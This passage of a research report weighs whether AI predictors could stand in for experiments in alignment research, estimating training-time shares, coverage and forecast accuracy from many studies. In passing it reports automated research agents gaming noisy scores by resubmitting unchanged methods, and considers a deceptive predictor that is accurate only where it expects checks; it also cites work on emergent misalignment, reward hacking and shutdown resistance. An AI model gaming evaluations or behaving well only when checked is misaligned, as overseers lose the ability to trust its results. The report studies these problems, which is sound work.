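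For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas and did three training runs for each, with different random seeds. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and passed it after 6.4 hours on average.

However, the humans never saw a result, so they couldn't revise their ideas. The agents' winning method was also picked for having the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so its score overstates how good it is. A team that tests 150 methods in 48 hours would test about 20 in its first 6.4 hours. The comparison may reflect the value of 20 rounds of feedback as much as who has better ideas. An accurate predictor could have given the humans some of that feedback.

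### Estimating the run share from the study

Five agents working for 48 hours have at most 240 agent-hours. Training 150 methods for half an hour each takes 75 hours, or about 31% of that time. Each agent posts its result before proposing the next method, so it mostly waits while a model trains, whereas a researcher might go home. If training became instant and nothing else changed, the team would finish at most $1/(1-0.31)$, or about 1.45, times as fast.

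This calculation leaves out evaluation. Each method was tested on 700 general-capability questions, which took minutes on one processor, and on three to five safety tests that averaged around 200 examples each. Some of the safety tests involved conversations of several turns or used a second model as judge. Chen and colleagues don't report the total evaluation time, but 10 to 20 minutes per method is a reasonable guess. Methods may also have had to wait in a queue to be evaluated.

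The run share is also larger if a team stopped after testing its 150 methods in 36 hours, because the same training then took up more of a shorter project. The table shows the run share for several cases, with the ceiling in brackets.

| Team stops after | Agent-hours | Training only | With 10 minutes of evaluation | With 20 minutes of evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 240 | 31% (1.45) | 42% (1.71) | 52% (2.09) |
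| 36 hours | 180 | 42% (1.71) | 56% (2.25) | 69% (3.27) |
| 24 hours | 120 | 63% (2.67) | 83% (6.00) | Impossible |

The last case is impossible because training and evaluation would take 125 hours and the agents had only 120. The 24-hour row is probably too extreme, since it leaves each agent at most 18 minutes per method to read, plan, write the paper and code, and get approval.

The estimate could be too high, because half an hour was a limit and some methods may have finished sooner. The best human idea for reducing deception needed only a few minutes of training, although generating the training examples on the same processor brought its total to about half an hour. If methods averaged 15 minutes, the training share over 48 hours would be 16% and the ceiling on the speedup would be 1.19.

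The number of methods trained is also uncertain. The agents proposed 1,601 methods for the ten failures, or 160 per failure, which fits the figure of roughly 150, but not every proposal reaches training. In a separate test on jailbreaks, agents proposed 1,188 methods and trained and scored only 453. If the main teams had trained the same share of their proposals, they would have trained about 61 methods per failure, and training would have taken 13% of their time.

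The figures for individual failures also differ from the average. An analysis of training data in the study's appendix covers only 34 methods for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. It includes at least 77% of the methods for each failure, so the team tried at most about 44 for reward hacking. Training with those methods would take at most 9% of the team's time over a full 48 hours, so eliminating it would speed up the team's work by a factor of at most 1.10.

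A run share of 30–55% seems plausible for a typical team in this study, which puts the ceiling between about 1.4 and 2.2. This share is within the 30–60% estimated earlier for human post-training projects, although the agents worked very differently. The study doesn't report how long the agents spent writing code and waiting for approval, so it gives no build-and-run share.

The study's costs also show that spending can be a poor measure of waiting, since training took a larger share of the agents' time than of the money. The agents cost about $4 an hour, or $960 for 240 hours. At Epoch AI's prices for H100s, 75 hours of training would cost $113 to $225, or 11–19% of the combined cost of agents and training. An H200 may cost somewhat more.

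### Larger models and longer tests

Chen and colleagues also ran twelve agents for a week on each of two larger models, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. Each agent had eight H100 processors. At $1.50 to $3 per processor-hour, the week costs about $24,000 to $48,000 per model, not counting the processors used for scoring. Many small research groups would struggle to pay that.

The agents had 2,016 agent-hours for each model. They scored 340 versions of the smaller model and 227 of the larger, or one every 5.9 and 8.9 agent-hours. In the main study, each scored version took 1.6 agent-hours, of which about 1.1 went to work other than training. If that work also took 1.1 hours here, runs would take up about 81% and 88% of the time, and eliminating them would speed up the research by at most about 5 and 8 times. These figures are speculative, because agents may plan more carefully when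 each run takes longer. Twelve agents also shared six scoring workers, so some of the extra time may have been spent queueing.

Much of this computing turned out to be unnecessary. The researchers produced the best version of the 72-billion-parameter model 80 hours before the end of the week, and the 112 versions that followed were no better. If they had known to stop then, they would have finished 1.9 times as fast without shortening any run.

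Experiments on larger models don't always take longer. In another test, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, trying more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, or less than 1.2 hours each. The researchers kept the cycle short by letting the agent change only the training data. A company with enough processors can also shorten the wait by dividing the work among more of them.

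Adding processors helps less when the behaviour being studied takes a long time to appear. A commenter on *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* argued that this will mainly slow capabilities research, because testing whether an AI system can do a week's work may take very long, while much alignment research can still use tasks that last minutes or hours. But Chen and colleagues expect some harder alignment failures to appear only when agents work for days, and they expect researchers to need many long runs to observe these failures reliably.

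If preparing a method takes 1.1 hours and testing it takes 48, testing takes up 98% of the time, and eliminating it would make the work at most about 45 times faster. An agent could avoid much of the waiting by testing dozens of methods at once, but it would need enough processors and would have to choose all the methods before seeing any results.

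## Which experiment results could a predictor supply?

The ceilings so far assume that predictions can replace every experiment in a project. Coverage, the share they could replace, is lower because researchers often need more from an experiment than a number. Coverage should be measured by experimental time rather than by number of questions. If a predictor answers nine of a project's ten questions but can't replace the training run that takes half of the experimental time, coverage is at most 50%.

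### Research with no result to predict

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on automating alignment research, sorts research into three kinds by how people judge its quality. In "number go up" research, people try to improve a clear metric, such as the rate at which a model flatters users or cheats on tasks. Ordinary empirical science also produces results, but someone has to judge whether the experiment was good, what the results mean and what to try next. Much alignment research is like this. In conceptual research, people think and argue about a question and reach a view without a result that shows who was right. One of Carlsmith's examples is the early proposal to supervise AI systems by having them debate each other.

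Carlsmith's distinction is about evaluating research, but it also matters for prediction. If the goal is to improve a metric, a predictor could supply the whole result. In ordinary science, it could supply the data and perhaps probabilities for competing interpretations, but researchers would still have to come up with hypotheses worth testing. Conceptual research has no experiment run for a predictor to replace, but this doesn't lower coverage because the build-and-run share never included conceptual work.

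Some conceptual questions later become empirical. Deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training to pursue other goals later, was a theoretical idea until models became capable enough for researchers to test parts of it. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) argues that the main bottleneck in alignment research is turning vague concerns into precise questions, rather than running experiments. For example, someone has to define deceptive alignment precisely enough to write a test for it and be confident that the test measures the right thing. The evidence for this argument is mostly the views of Africa's colleagues and other labs. If the argument is right, a predictor would mainly speed up work that isn't the main bottleneck.

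Other questions have no experimental result because they are about what people should want. Suppose a user asks a model to help plan a legal but dangerous stunt. An experiment can measure how often the model refuses, and a survey can measure how many people approve. A predictor might forecast both numbers, but the developers would still have to judge whether the model should refuse.

Bengio and colleagues accept this limit in their 2026 paper on the Scientist AI proposal. Their design records a contested moral claim only as a fact about who said what, and the paper offers no guarantee that the system would find the moral truth, even if there is one. LawZero explains that the predictor could estimate whether an action violates a given principle, but someone else has to choose the principle. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) called that a social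 choice and hoped people would make it democratically.

Choosing a measure of alignment raises a similar problem. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, built a system that predicts whether fine-tuning a model on a dataset will make a named failure, such as deception, more common. They measured each failure with 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned answer. When they used the system to remove suspect examples from real training data, the resulting models usually did better on these questions but showed no clear benefit in tests with open-ended conversations. Even if the researchers could predict the multiple-choice score perfectly, they still wouldn't know how much that score matters.

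### Experiments sorted by purpose

A predictor is most useful when researchers have fully specified an intervention and lack only its score. The automated alignment researchers described in the previous section, for example, had to write down each method's objective, data and training settings in advance, and a monitor rejected write-ups that left out details needed to repeat the run (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026).

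If a predictor had picked the 15 most promising of the roughly 150 methods for each failure, the agents could have skipped 90% of the training runs. The predictor would also have had to estimate scores for the other 135 or so, because the agents used earlier scores to choose later methods. The winning method would still have needed a real run to confirm its score and produce the improved model.

The measured scores were noisy. In 26 of the 39 cases of cheating that the researchers confirmed, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Because of this noise, an accurate forecast of a method's average score could be about as useful as one real run.

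The accuracy a forecast needs depends on the decision it informs. In one test, *From Data to Behavior* (2026) predicted that a model would show a hidden preference 23.2% of the time after fine-tuning, and the actual rate was 63.4%. That forecast is accurate enough to reject the dataset, but not to estimate how common the behaviour will be. On two other models, the method used about a tenth to a quarter of the processor time needed for the fine-tuning it would replace.

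Many experiments also produce something that the next step needs. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) is about emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow, flawed data makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. The researchers fine-tuned three models, on medical, financial and sports data, and found that 27–35% of the models' answers to unrelated prompts were misaligned. They then compared the models' internals. A predictor might have supplied the three percentages or warned the researchers about datasets that wouldn't work, but the comparison required the trained models.

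Researchers may also need transcripts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next reply. This let them estimate how often the new model would misbehave after release and look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed. A predicted rate would replace the estimate but not the search for new kinds of misbehaviour.

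In exploratory work, researchers do not yet have a clear question to put to a predictor. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Emergent Misalignment* recounts that the researchers who discovered the effect were following up something odd they had noticed during other research. Before then, nobody had much reason to ask a predictor about it. A partial solution is to forecast whether a dataset will cause any misalignment, without naming the kind. Chen, Lee and colleagues rated how strongly each dataset pushed a model towards its most likely failure, and the rating correlated at 0.79 with the number of failures that later emerged. Such a warning would help researchers choose where to look, but they would still have to run an experiment to find out what was wrong.

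Some experiments are meant to convince other people. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) supports its case by fine-tuning models on harmless data about aesthetic and scatological preferences. Between 4.5% and 5.9% of the models' coherent answers were misaligned, about the same share as another team had found after training on deliberately harmful code. If the paper had reported only a forecast of 5%, a critic could have dismissed that figure by doubting the predictor.

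Safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, face the same difficulty. Carlsmith considers them partly conceptual because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one judgement of risk. Forecasts could be part of that evidence, but whoever approves a release will probably also want tests of the actual model.

Researchers can't run experiments on systems more capable than any yet built, so they test weaker models and extrapolate. Chen, Lee and colleagues imitated this by fitting their forecaster to results from 12 weaker models and testing it on five stronger ones. Chen, Wen and Kirchner suggest training a forecaster on past generations of models, so that it learns to predict the next generation's failures from what developers know about the current one. Such predictions could help developers decide which tests to build first, which might be very valuable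 even without shortening any planned experiment.

The coverage figures below are informed guesses and assume an accurate predictor.

| What researchers need | What a forecast can do | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A score for a specified intervention | Replace most runs, except for the methods chosen | 70–90% |
| A trained model, activations or transcripts | Replace some checks and failed attempts | 10–30% |
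| Exploration before the question is clear | Help choose where to look | 0–20% |
| Evidence that must convince others | Help choose what to run | 0–10% |
| Behaviour of more capable systems | Replace a few tests on weaker models and help choose new ones | 0–20% |

One run often serves several purposes, and a forecast can replace the run only if the forecast serves all of them. The honesty project at the start of the report needed scores and also had to persuade readers that honesty fine-tuning works.

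Post-training research compares many specified methods, so its coverage might be 50–80%. For evaluations, 20–50% seems plausible, because people often need to see results from the actual model. Coverage for interpretability might be 10–30%, since most of its experiments examine the inside of a real model. Interpretability therefore cannot come close to the ceilings of 1.67 to 2.5 given for it earlier.

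### The case for wide coverage

These guesses may be too low if the predictor can do much more than estimate a score. Researchers could question the Scientist AI about an experiment as they now explore a dataset. They might ask whether an improvement in honesty lasts through long conversations, or which of five test settings improves least. If it could predict well enough how training changes behaviour, it could also write the transcripts that a model would probably produce once trained. Researchers reading them might notice something they had not thought to ask.

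A predictor could do some of the exploring by assigning probabilities to thousands of statements about an experiment and listing those where its probabilities differ most from what the researchers expected.

It would also state its uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues' 2025 proposal does this by averaging over theories:

$$P(\text{result} \mid \text{data}) = \sum_{\text{theories}} P(\text{result} \mid \text{theory}) \times P(\text{theory} \mid \text{data}).$$

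Suppose one theory says that honesty training generalises across subjects, and another says that it only teaches a style of answering. Based on the data, the first theory has a 60% probability of being right and the second has 40%. If an experiment has a 90% chance of success under the first theory and 20% under the second, its overall chance of success is $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.62$. Researchers could also see that the two predictions differ, so the experiment is worth running to help decide between the theories.

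If all of this worked, researchers would still run experiments mainly to obtain trained models and to convince other people. But no existing system comes close to this, and there are serious doubts about whether one could.

### Can surprising results be predicted?

The most valuable results are often surprising, and a predictor learns from the same past results that failed to prepare researchers for them. The discoverers of emergent misalignment, before publishing their findings, asked other researchers to rate how surprising each result would be in a long list of possible results that included the real ones, unlabeled. Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025) quotes Owain Evans, one of the discoverers, as saying that those researchers found the real results highly surprising. Evans also said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that he wasn't aware of any theory that had predicted them.

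Asking people for their predictions in advance matters because results can look obvious afterwards. *On Emergent Misalignment* reports that some commenters claimed these results were obvious. But the survey was small, and it only shows what surprised people, so an AI predictor might have done better.

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) compared people and models directly in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They built 6,575 small datasets that each change a model's behaviour in a way that is hard to foresee from reading the data. For example, a model trained on one dataset of everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress responds to criticism with repetitive apologies.

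In a test on 64 of the datasets, 21 machine-learning researchers tried to pick the intended side effect from a list of eight behaviours. They were right 21% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 57% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Many datasets caused more than one of the eight behaviours. If any of these counts as correct, the model's score rises to 86%, the researchers' to 63% and that of random guessing to 50%. Most of the model's extra correct answers came from choosing "resisting shutdown", which two thirds of the datasets caused.

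So a model can partly predict results that surprise experts. It's unclear how far this extends, because Ye and colleagues searched for effects that AI judges failed to foresee. Across the collection, three OpenAI models all missed the intended effect for 20% of the datasets. Some effects failed to reappear when the researchers trained on the same data again. No predictor could reliably forecast those effects, but running the experiment once wouldn't establish them either.

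Suppose a well-calibrated predictor is 95% confident about the result of each of 100 experiments. About five of its predictions will be wrong, and researchers who skip all 100 experiments will miss those surprises. They may learn more from those five results than from the other 95 together. Running ten of the experiments at random would catch only 0.5 surprises on average. Over time, such checks would show whether predictions made with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time, but they would miss most of the surprises.

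In information theory, a yes-or-no experiment with even odds gives one bit of information, while one whose result is 95% predictable gives about 0.29 bits on average. If both take the same resources, researchers can therefore expect to learn more by skipping the second kind and running the first. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests AI systems' judgement about experiments, gives this as the reason that prediction helps a researcher with limited compute. In practice, researchers might also want to run an experiment when the predictor is confident of a result they find hard to believe. The forecast would then have pointed them to a surprising result without saving a run.

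### Predictions far from past data

Predictors are likely to do worst on new methods and new kinds of model, where experiments are often most useful. Ye and colleagues developed their datasets on a model with 1.7 billion parameters and then tried them on five others. For 72% of the datasets, the side effect appeared in all five, which suggests that many effects depend more on the data than on the particular model. That share was 84% when the three OpenAI models had all predicted the effect correctly, but 53% when all three had missed it. Effects that are hard to predict are therefore also harder to forecast from one model to another.

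A predictor may also need to know a model's training history. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) shows that training on certain documents can link two behaviours, so that later fine-tuning on one brings out the other. A predictor given only the fine-tuning data and the model's current behaviour could miss this link. Developers could supply the full history, but outside researchers often don't have it.

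Some evidence suggests that knowledge carries over between areas. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) had language models choose which AI experiments to run in several research environments. Knowledge from earlier experiments in the same environment raised the best improvement found by 15.8%, and knowledge from other environments raised it by 11.6%. These experiments covered existing stages of model development, so they are weaker evidence about new kinds of systems.

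*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that a system that never acts can't learn what causes what, because passively collected data can fit several causal explanations. A commenter replied that ordinary assumptions help a lot, such as that causes come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. A better reply may be that the predictor's data would include results of experiments other people ran.

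But that reply also implies a limit on coverage across the field. The records in *Language Models as AI Research World Models* represent more than 171,000 H100 hours. If every team skipped its experiments, predictors would soon have no new results to learn from.

### Checking the predictor and letting it abstain

A predictor used for alignment research is an AI system that researchers have to check. Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating work directly and evaluating the process that produced it. Researchers can check many forecasts directly, by running a random sample of the experiments. They can't do this for forecasts about systems that nobody has built yet, so they would have to trust the predictor's training or assume that its accuracy on the forecasts they can check extends to the ones they can't. A deceptive predictor could be accurate wherever it expected a check and wrong elsewhere.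 The Scientist AI's training is meant to make this unlikely, but researchers would need evidence that it had worked before relying on the forecasts.

The predictor would be safer to use if it could abstain when unsure. In his 2025 talk, Bengio described a version that answers true, false or unknown. He argued that, with enough data and computing, its confident answers would be trustworthy, although it might answer "unknown" to a question it could have worked out. For uncertain events, researchers could ask whether the probability lies in a given range, such as 0.90 to 0.95.

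Every abstention lowers coverage. Suppose a calibrated predictor is at least 95% confident about 40 of 100 equally long experiments, 80–95% confident about another 30, and less confident about the rest. Researchers who accept only the predictions in the first group get 40% coverage and should expect at most two wrong answers. If they also accept those in the second group, coverage rises to 70%, but they should expect up to six more wrong answers.

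Predictions can stand in for experiments only if the predictor can identify which ones are likely to be wrong. *SciPredict* (2026) asked language models to forecast experiments in the natural sciences and to rate how predictable each outcome was without running the experiment. The models' ratings were a poor guide to the accuracy of their forecasts.

The Scientist AI would also abstain when answering seemed dangerous. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin, and the system withholds its estimate. Alignment researchers often need to know whether a jailbreak will work or which training data would make a model deceptive. A cautious predictor might refuse to answer some of these questions even when it could do so accurately, unless its operators made exceptions for trusted researchers.

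## How accurately can AI models predict experiment results?

The coverage estimates above assume an accurate predictor. Researchers have tested the accuracy of current models in three ways. They have asked models which of two ideas will work better, asked them to estimate a numerical result, and checked whether the predictions they state more confidence in are right more often.

Reliable confidence matters most when a team uses predictions to decide which experiments to skip. Suppose one model picks the better idea in 77 of 100 comparisons but assigns the same confidence to every pick. A team that skips the experiments for 30 of these comparisons should expect about seven wrong answers and won't know which they are. Suppose a second model assigns 95% confidence to 30 comparisons, gets about 95% of those right, and does no better than chance on the other 70. It gets only about 64 of the 100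 right, but the team can skip the experiments for the 30 high-confidence comparisons and expect one or two errors.

A predictor is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often things happen, so that about 80% of the statements it rates at 80% turn out to be true. If 60% of a lab's experiments succeed, a predictor that gives each one a 60% chance of success is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the lab choose which to skip. A useful predictor also has to give probabilities close to 0 or 1 fairly often.

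### Choosing the better of two ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues built a test from conference papers. Each question gives a research goal, such as making jailbreaks succeed as often as possible on several benchmarks, and summaries of two competing ideas from the same paper, without their results. The correct answer is the idea that did better on more of the benchmarks. In all 1,585 test pairs, at least one idea appeared after 1 June 2024, when the training data of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ended, so it could not have memorized the comparison.

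Their system searches for papers from before that date, summarizes the full texts and discards irrelevant ones. A version of GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on the results of 6,000 older pairs, then reads the summaries and chooses an idea. It was right on 77% of the test pairs. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 51% with the same search tool, and o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, did about as well. Fine-tuning the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo raised its score only from 45% to 54%, which suggests that the training pairs don't contain an easy trick that any model could learn.

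Wen and colleagues compare the untrained models to random guessing, which may be a little harsh. They showed each pair of ideas in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the right idea both times. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%. A score of 51% could come from a model that has some skill but often changes its answer with the order, or from one that consistently picks ideas with some irrelevant feature.

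Twenty-five researchers also judged 45 harder pairs about language models. Five researchers judged each pair, spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), compared with 29 (64.4%) for the system. Counting only the best researcher on each topic would raise the human score to 27 (60%), but this overstates human accuracy because it picks the best people after seeing their scores. With only 45 pairs, the 95% interval for the system's accuracy is about 50% to 78%. The test is therefore better evidence that experts find these predictions hard than that the system is much better at them.

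Published papers are also an easier test than working researchers face, because authors tend to publish ideas that worked. Wen and colleagues therefore used 35 unpublished ideas for prompting language models, none of which had appeared online. An AI agent had proposed half of the ideas and researchers the other half, and other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours testing each one. Wen and colleagues compared each idea with its baseline, which left 33 pairs after they removed ties.

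The system was right on 21 of the 33, or 63.6%. Someone choosing at random would do at least that well about 8% of the time, and always betting against the new idea might also beat 50%. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that accuracy on new ideas is lower than 77%. An accuracy of 64% would help a researcher decide which idea to spend 103 hours on first, but few people would accept it as a substitute for the experiment's result.

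The system could also have relied on superficial features, such as how complicated an idea sounds. To check, Wen and colleagues had a language model propose features that might explain the system's choices, and kept 289 of them. Averaged across these features, accuracy was 81% on pairs where the winning idea had the feature and 69% on the others. The system seems to rely on such features somewhat, but it doesn't depend on any one of them.

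A much smaller model can learn the same task. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, collected 11,488 idea pairs from Papers with Code, a website that ranked published methods by benchmark score. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and tested it on 869 unseen pairs. The fine-tuned model got 77.1% right, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without fine-tuning. A model again had to pick the right idea in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%, and Qwen3-8B scored no better than that before fine-tuning.

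There are two reasons to expect lower accuracy in practice. First, the dataset leaves out pairs with similar scores. In the hardest group, the two scores were about one standard deviation apart on the leaderboard, and accuracy was 71%, compared with about 85% for wider gaps. Researchers who compare variants of one method often care about smaller differences. Second, the training and test ideas come from the same years. On 705 pairs from papers published in other fields in 2024 or later, the best version of the model scored 49% and GPT-5 scored 46%. Some of these pairs have similar scores, so the new fields and dates aren't the only cause of the drop.

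The version that scored 49% also did best on the test set from Wen and colleagues, with 67.5%. However, its explanations were often superficial. It sometimes preferred an idea for being more recent, even though the descriptions contained no dates. Such explanations would be of little use to a researcher who wanted to check its reasoning before skipping an experiment.

Zheng and colleagues (2026), *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, and *TasteVal* also use predictions to decide which experiments to spend a limited budget on.

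### Estimating the size of an effect

Knowing which of two ideas is better doesn't tell a researcher how much it helps. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked models to predict the score itself. They used eight past competitions from Kaggle, a machine-learning contest website, with tasks such as recognizing dog breeds and predicting taxi fares. For each task, they started with a middling solution. Three models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3) each proposed four changes to it, then two further changes to each of the four new solutions. That makes 12 ideas per model and task, or 288 in total.

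To get a mix of outcomes, the researchers asked for half of the ideas to improve the score and half to worsen it, while still looking sensible. The model that proposed an idea also wrote its code, and each run could take at most 15 minutes. They excluded 19 ideas because the run failed or a model gave no usable prediction, which left 269.

Five models then predicted the new score for each idea. Each model saw the task, the current code and its score, the idea, and the code implementing it. Since a change of 0.01 means something different on each task, the researchers divided every change by σ, the standard deviation of the actual changes on that task. A change of +1σ is an improvement of typical size.

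Their main measure of accuracy is *R-squared*, the fraction by which the predictions reduce the average squared error compared with guessing the average result for every one of the 269 ideas. The predictions are first corrected for any general tendency to be too high or too low. R-squared is 0 if the predictions don't help at all and 1 if they leave no error.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an R-squared of 0.49. This means its squared error was about half that of always guessing the average result. Its typical error was $\sqrt{1-0.49}$, or about 71%, of that baseline's, a reduction of 29%.

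| Model | R-squared | Right direction | Predicted change per 1σ of actual change | Actual change per 1σ of predicted change (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61σ | 0.8σ |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57σ | 0.7σ |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56σ | 0.7σ |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25σ | 0.7σ |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21σ | 0.6σ |

All five models underestimated large effects. When an idea improved the score by 2σ, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2σ on average. Researchers should still scale its predictions down a little, because the actual change grows by only about 0.8σ for each additional 1σ it predicts. Someone deciding whether to skip an experiment needs this second figure, because they know the prediction but not the result. It is in the last column of the table and comes from dividing R-squared by the figure in the column before it. Both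 patterns occur together because the models miss some large effects and predict others that don't happen.

For example, GPT-6 Astra suggested a stronger penalty on large weights in the dog-breed classifier and predicted that it would worsen the score. Opus 5.5 also predicted a worse score, with a change of −1.29σ, but the score improved by 1.00σ. On a task about requests for free pizza, Opus 5.5 predicted that one new piece of input data would improve the score by 2.96σ, and it improved by 2.75σ. Kimi K3 had predicted that the same change would worsen the score.

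Accuracy also varied widely by task. Opus 5.5 had an R-squared of 0.94 on classifying toxic comments but only 0.39 on dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0.81 on one task to 0.02 on another. There are only about 34 ideas per task, so some of this variation is probably due to chance. Still, a team would need to compare some predictions with its own results before assuming that the average applies to its experiments.

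Researchers who consult a predictor before coding can show it only a description of their idea. When Bansal and colleagues showed the models the idea without the code, the three strongest became less accurate, although most of the differences were within the margin of error. In a separate test, two models implemented the same 66 ideas, and 58 of these gave nearly the same result in both implementations. So a clear description usually determines the result fairly well, and predicting before coding may reduce accuracy only a little. Longer reasoning helped the stronger models, and Opus 5.5's score rose from 0.35 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at its highest.

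These figures may understate the models' accuracy. The researchers ran each idea only once, so some of the apparent errors may come from random variation between runs, and even a perfect predictor would score below 1. The models also weren't trained on past results of this kind, and such training made a large difference in the tests on idea pairs. On the other hand, the tasks were small, and the experiments most worth skipping take much longer than 15 minutes. Bansal and colleagues conclude that predictions can help researchers choose which experiments to run but can't yet replace running them. Under a simple statistical model, Opus 5.5's top-ranked idea would give about 70% of the gain from the best idea.

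### Knowing which predictions to trust

*SciPredict* tested how accurately AI models predict experiment results, using 405 questions from physics, chemistry and biology. The questions come from papers published after March 2025, which is later than the models' training data. About 40% are multiple-choice, and the rest ask for a number or a short explanation. Fifteen models answered between 14% and 26% of the questions correctly, and experts answering questions in their own subfields got about 20% right. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions and getting everything else wrong would give a score of 10–13%.

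The models and the experts also rated from 1 to 5 how feasible it was to answer each question without running the experiment. Experts were right about 5% of the time on the questions they rated lowest and about 80% of the time on those they rated highest. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave, and their stated confidence was no more informative. The experts could therefore have used their ratings to skip a few experiments at a moderate risk of error, but the models' ratings gave no basis for skipping any.

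Correcting the models' stated probabilities would not solve this. If a model is right 20% of the time at every level of confidence, the correction would assign 20% confidence to every prediction, which is calibrated but doesn't show which predictions are more likely to be right. The experts' ratings did predict which questions the models would get right, so a researcher could use such ratings to pick easier questions for a model to answer. But the experts already do well on the questions they consider feasible, so the model might not add much.

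The models in that test date from 2025 or earlier. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) has newer results from chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine. AI agents ranked possible experimental conditions by the outcome they expected. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match, ranged from 0.23 for the worst agent to 0.48 for the best. The agents' rankings also resembled each other much more than they resembled the real results. Agreement among several models is therefore a poor substitute for calibration, at least in these fields.

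### How far this carries over to alignment

Few of the questions in these tests concern safety. The test set from Wen and colleagues includes comparisons of jailbreak methods, and alignment was one of the five topics the human experts judged. But each topic had only 6 to 12 pairs, too few to give a useful score for any single topic. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, the task closest to safety is classifying toxic comments, where Opus 5.5 did very well. That task measures a classifier's accuracy, which is quite different from how a language model behaves after training.

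The most direct evidence comes from Chen, Lee and colleagues, who used more than 5,000 questions to train and test the misalignment forecaster described in the previous section. They count a failure as having appeared only if fine-tuning increased its frequency more than harmless training did. They mainly report a ranking score, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the failure appeared than to one where it didn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

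Without special training, 17 leading models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. On a version of the test where half of the correct answers were "yes", GPT-5.6 Sol got 48.8% right and Claude Fable 5 got 51.0%, which is about chance. Models also did badly at predicting how training would change their own behaviour, with a ranking score of 0.45. Being good at machine learning in general apparently doesn't make a model good at predicting experiment results.

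The researchers' own forecaster did much better because it splits the problem into parts. An AI agent reads the dataset and rates how strongly the data pushes a model towards the failure in question, and towards misbehaviour in general. A simple statistical formula then combines these ratings with how often that failure appeared in earlier training runs and how often the model already shows it. The forecaster's ranking score was 0.80, and its accuracy on the balanced test was 69.7%. It was also well calibrated, with probabilities that differed from the actual frequencies by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 11 or 12 for leading models without training.

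When GPT-5.6 Sol received the same four numbers in its prompt, it ranked the cases almost as well, with a score of 0.785, but its probabilities were less accurate than a constant guess. Its Brier score was 0.206. This is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the failure appeared, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The failure appeared in about 22% of the test cases, so always answering "22%" would score $0.22 \times 0.78$, or about 0.17.

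The trained forecaster scored 0.134, about 22% lower than the score from always answering "22%". This is comparable to an R-squared of 0.22, less than half of what Opus 5.5 achieved on the Kaggle tasks, although yes-or-no outcomes tend to give lower values. The result covers only one kind of experiment, supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, with misalignment measured by multiple-choice questions. More data of the same kind may not help much, because accuracy levelled off after about 1,000 training cases.

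Smaller studies suggest that other alignment results are also hard for both people and AI models to predict. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) collected predictions of the main results of six new AI safety experiments before the experiments were run. Researchers' predictions were fully correct 39.8% of the time, and those of ten AI models were fully correct 34–47% of the time.

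Forecasts of evaluations can be badly wrong as well. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports forecasts of a trial that tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. The median forecasts were that 12% of novices with only internet access and 27% of those who could also use language models would complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. A developer who had relied on the forecasts instead of the trial would have greatly overestimated the risk.

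*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes close to testing whether models can predict which of two alignment ideas will work better. Models chose between pairs of AI safety research proposals, and Claude Fable 5 matched the preferences of experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. The researchers would match each other on an estimated 77%. But this measures which proposals researchers like, and Wen and colleagues found that researchers' expectations can be a poor guide to what works.

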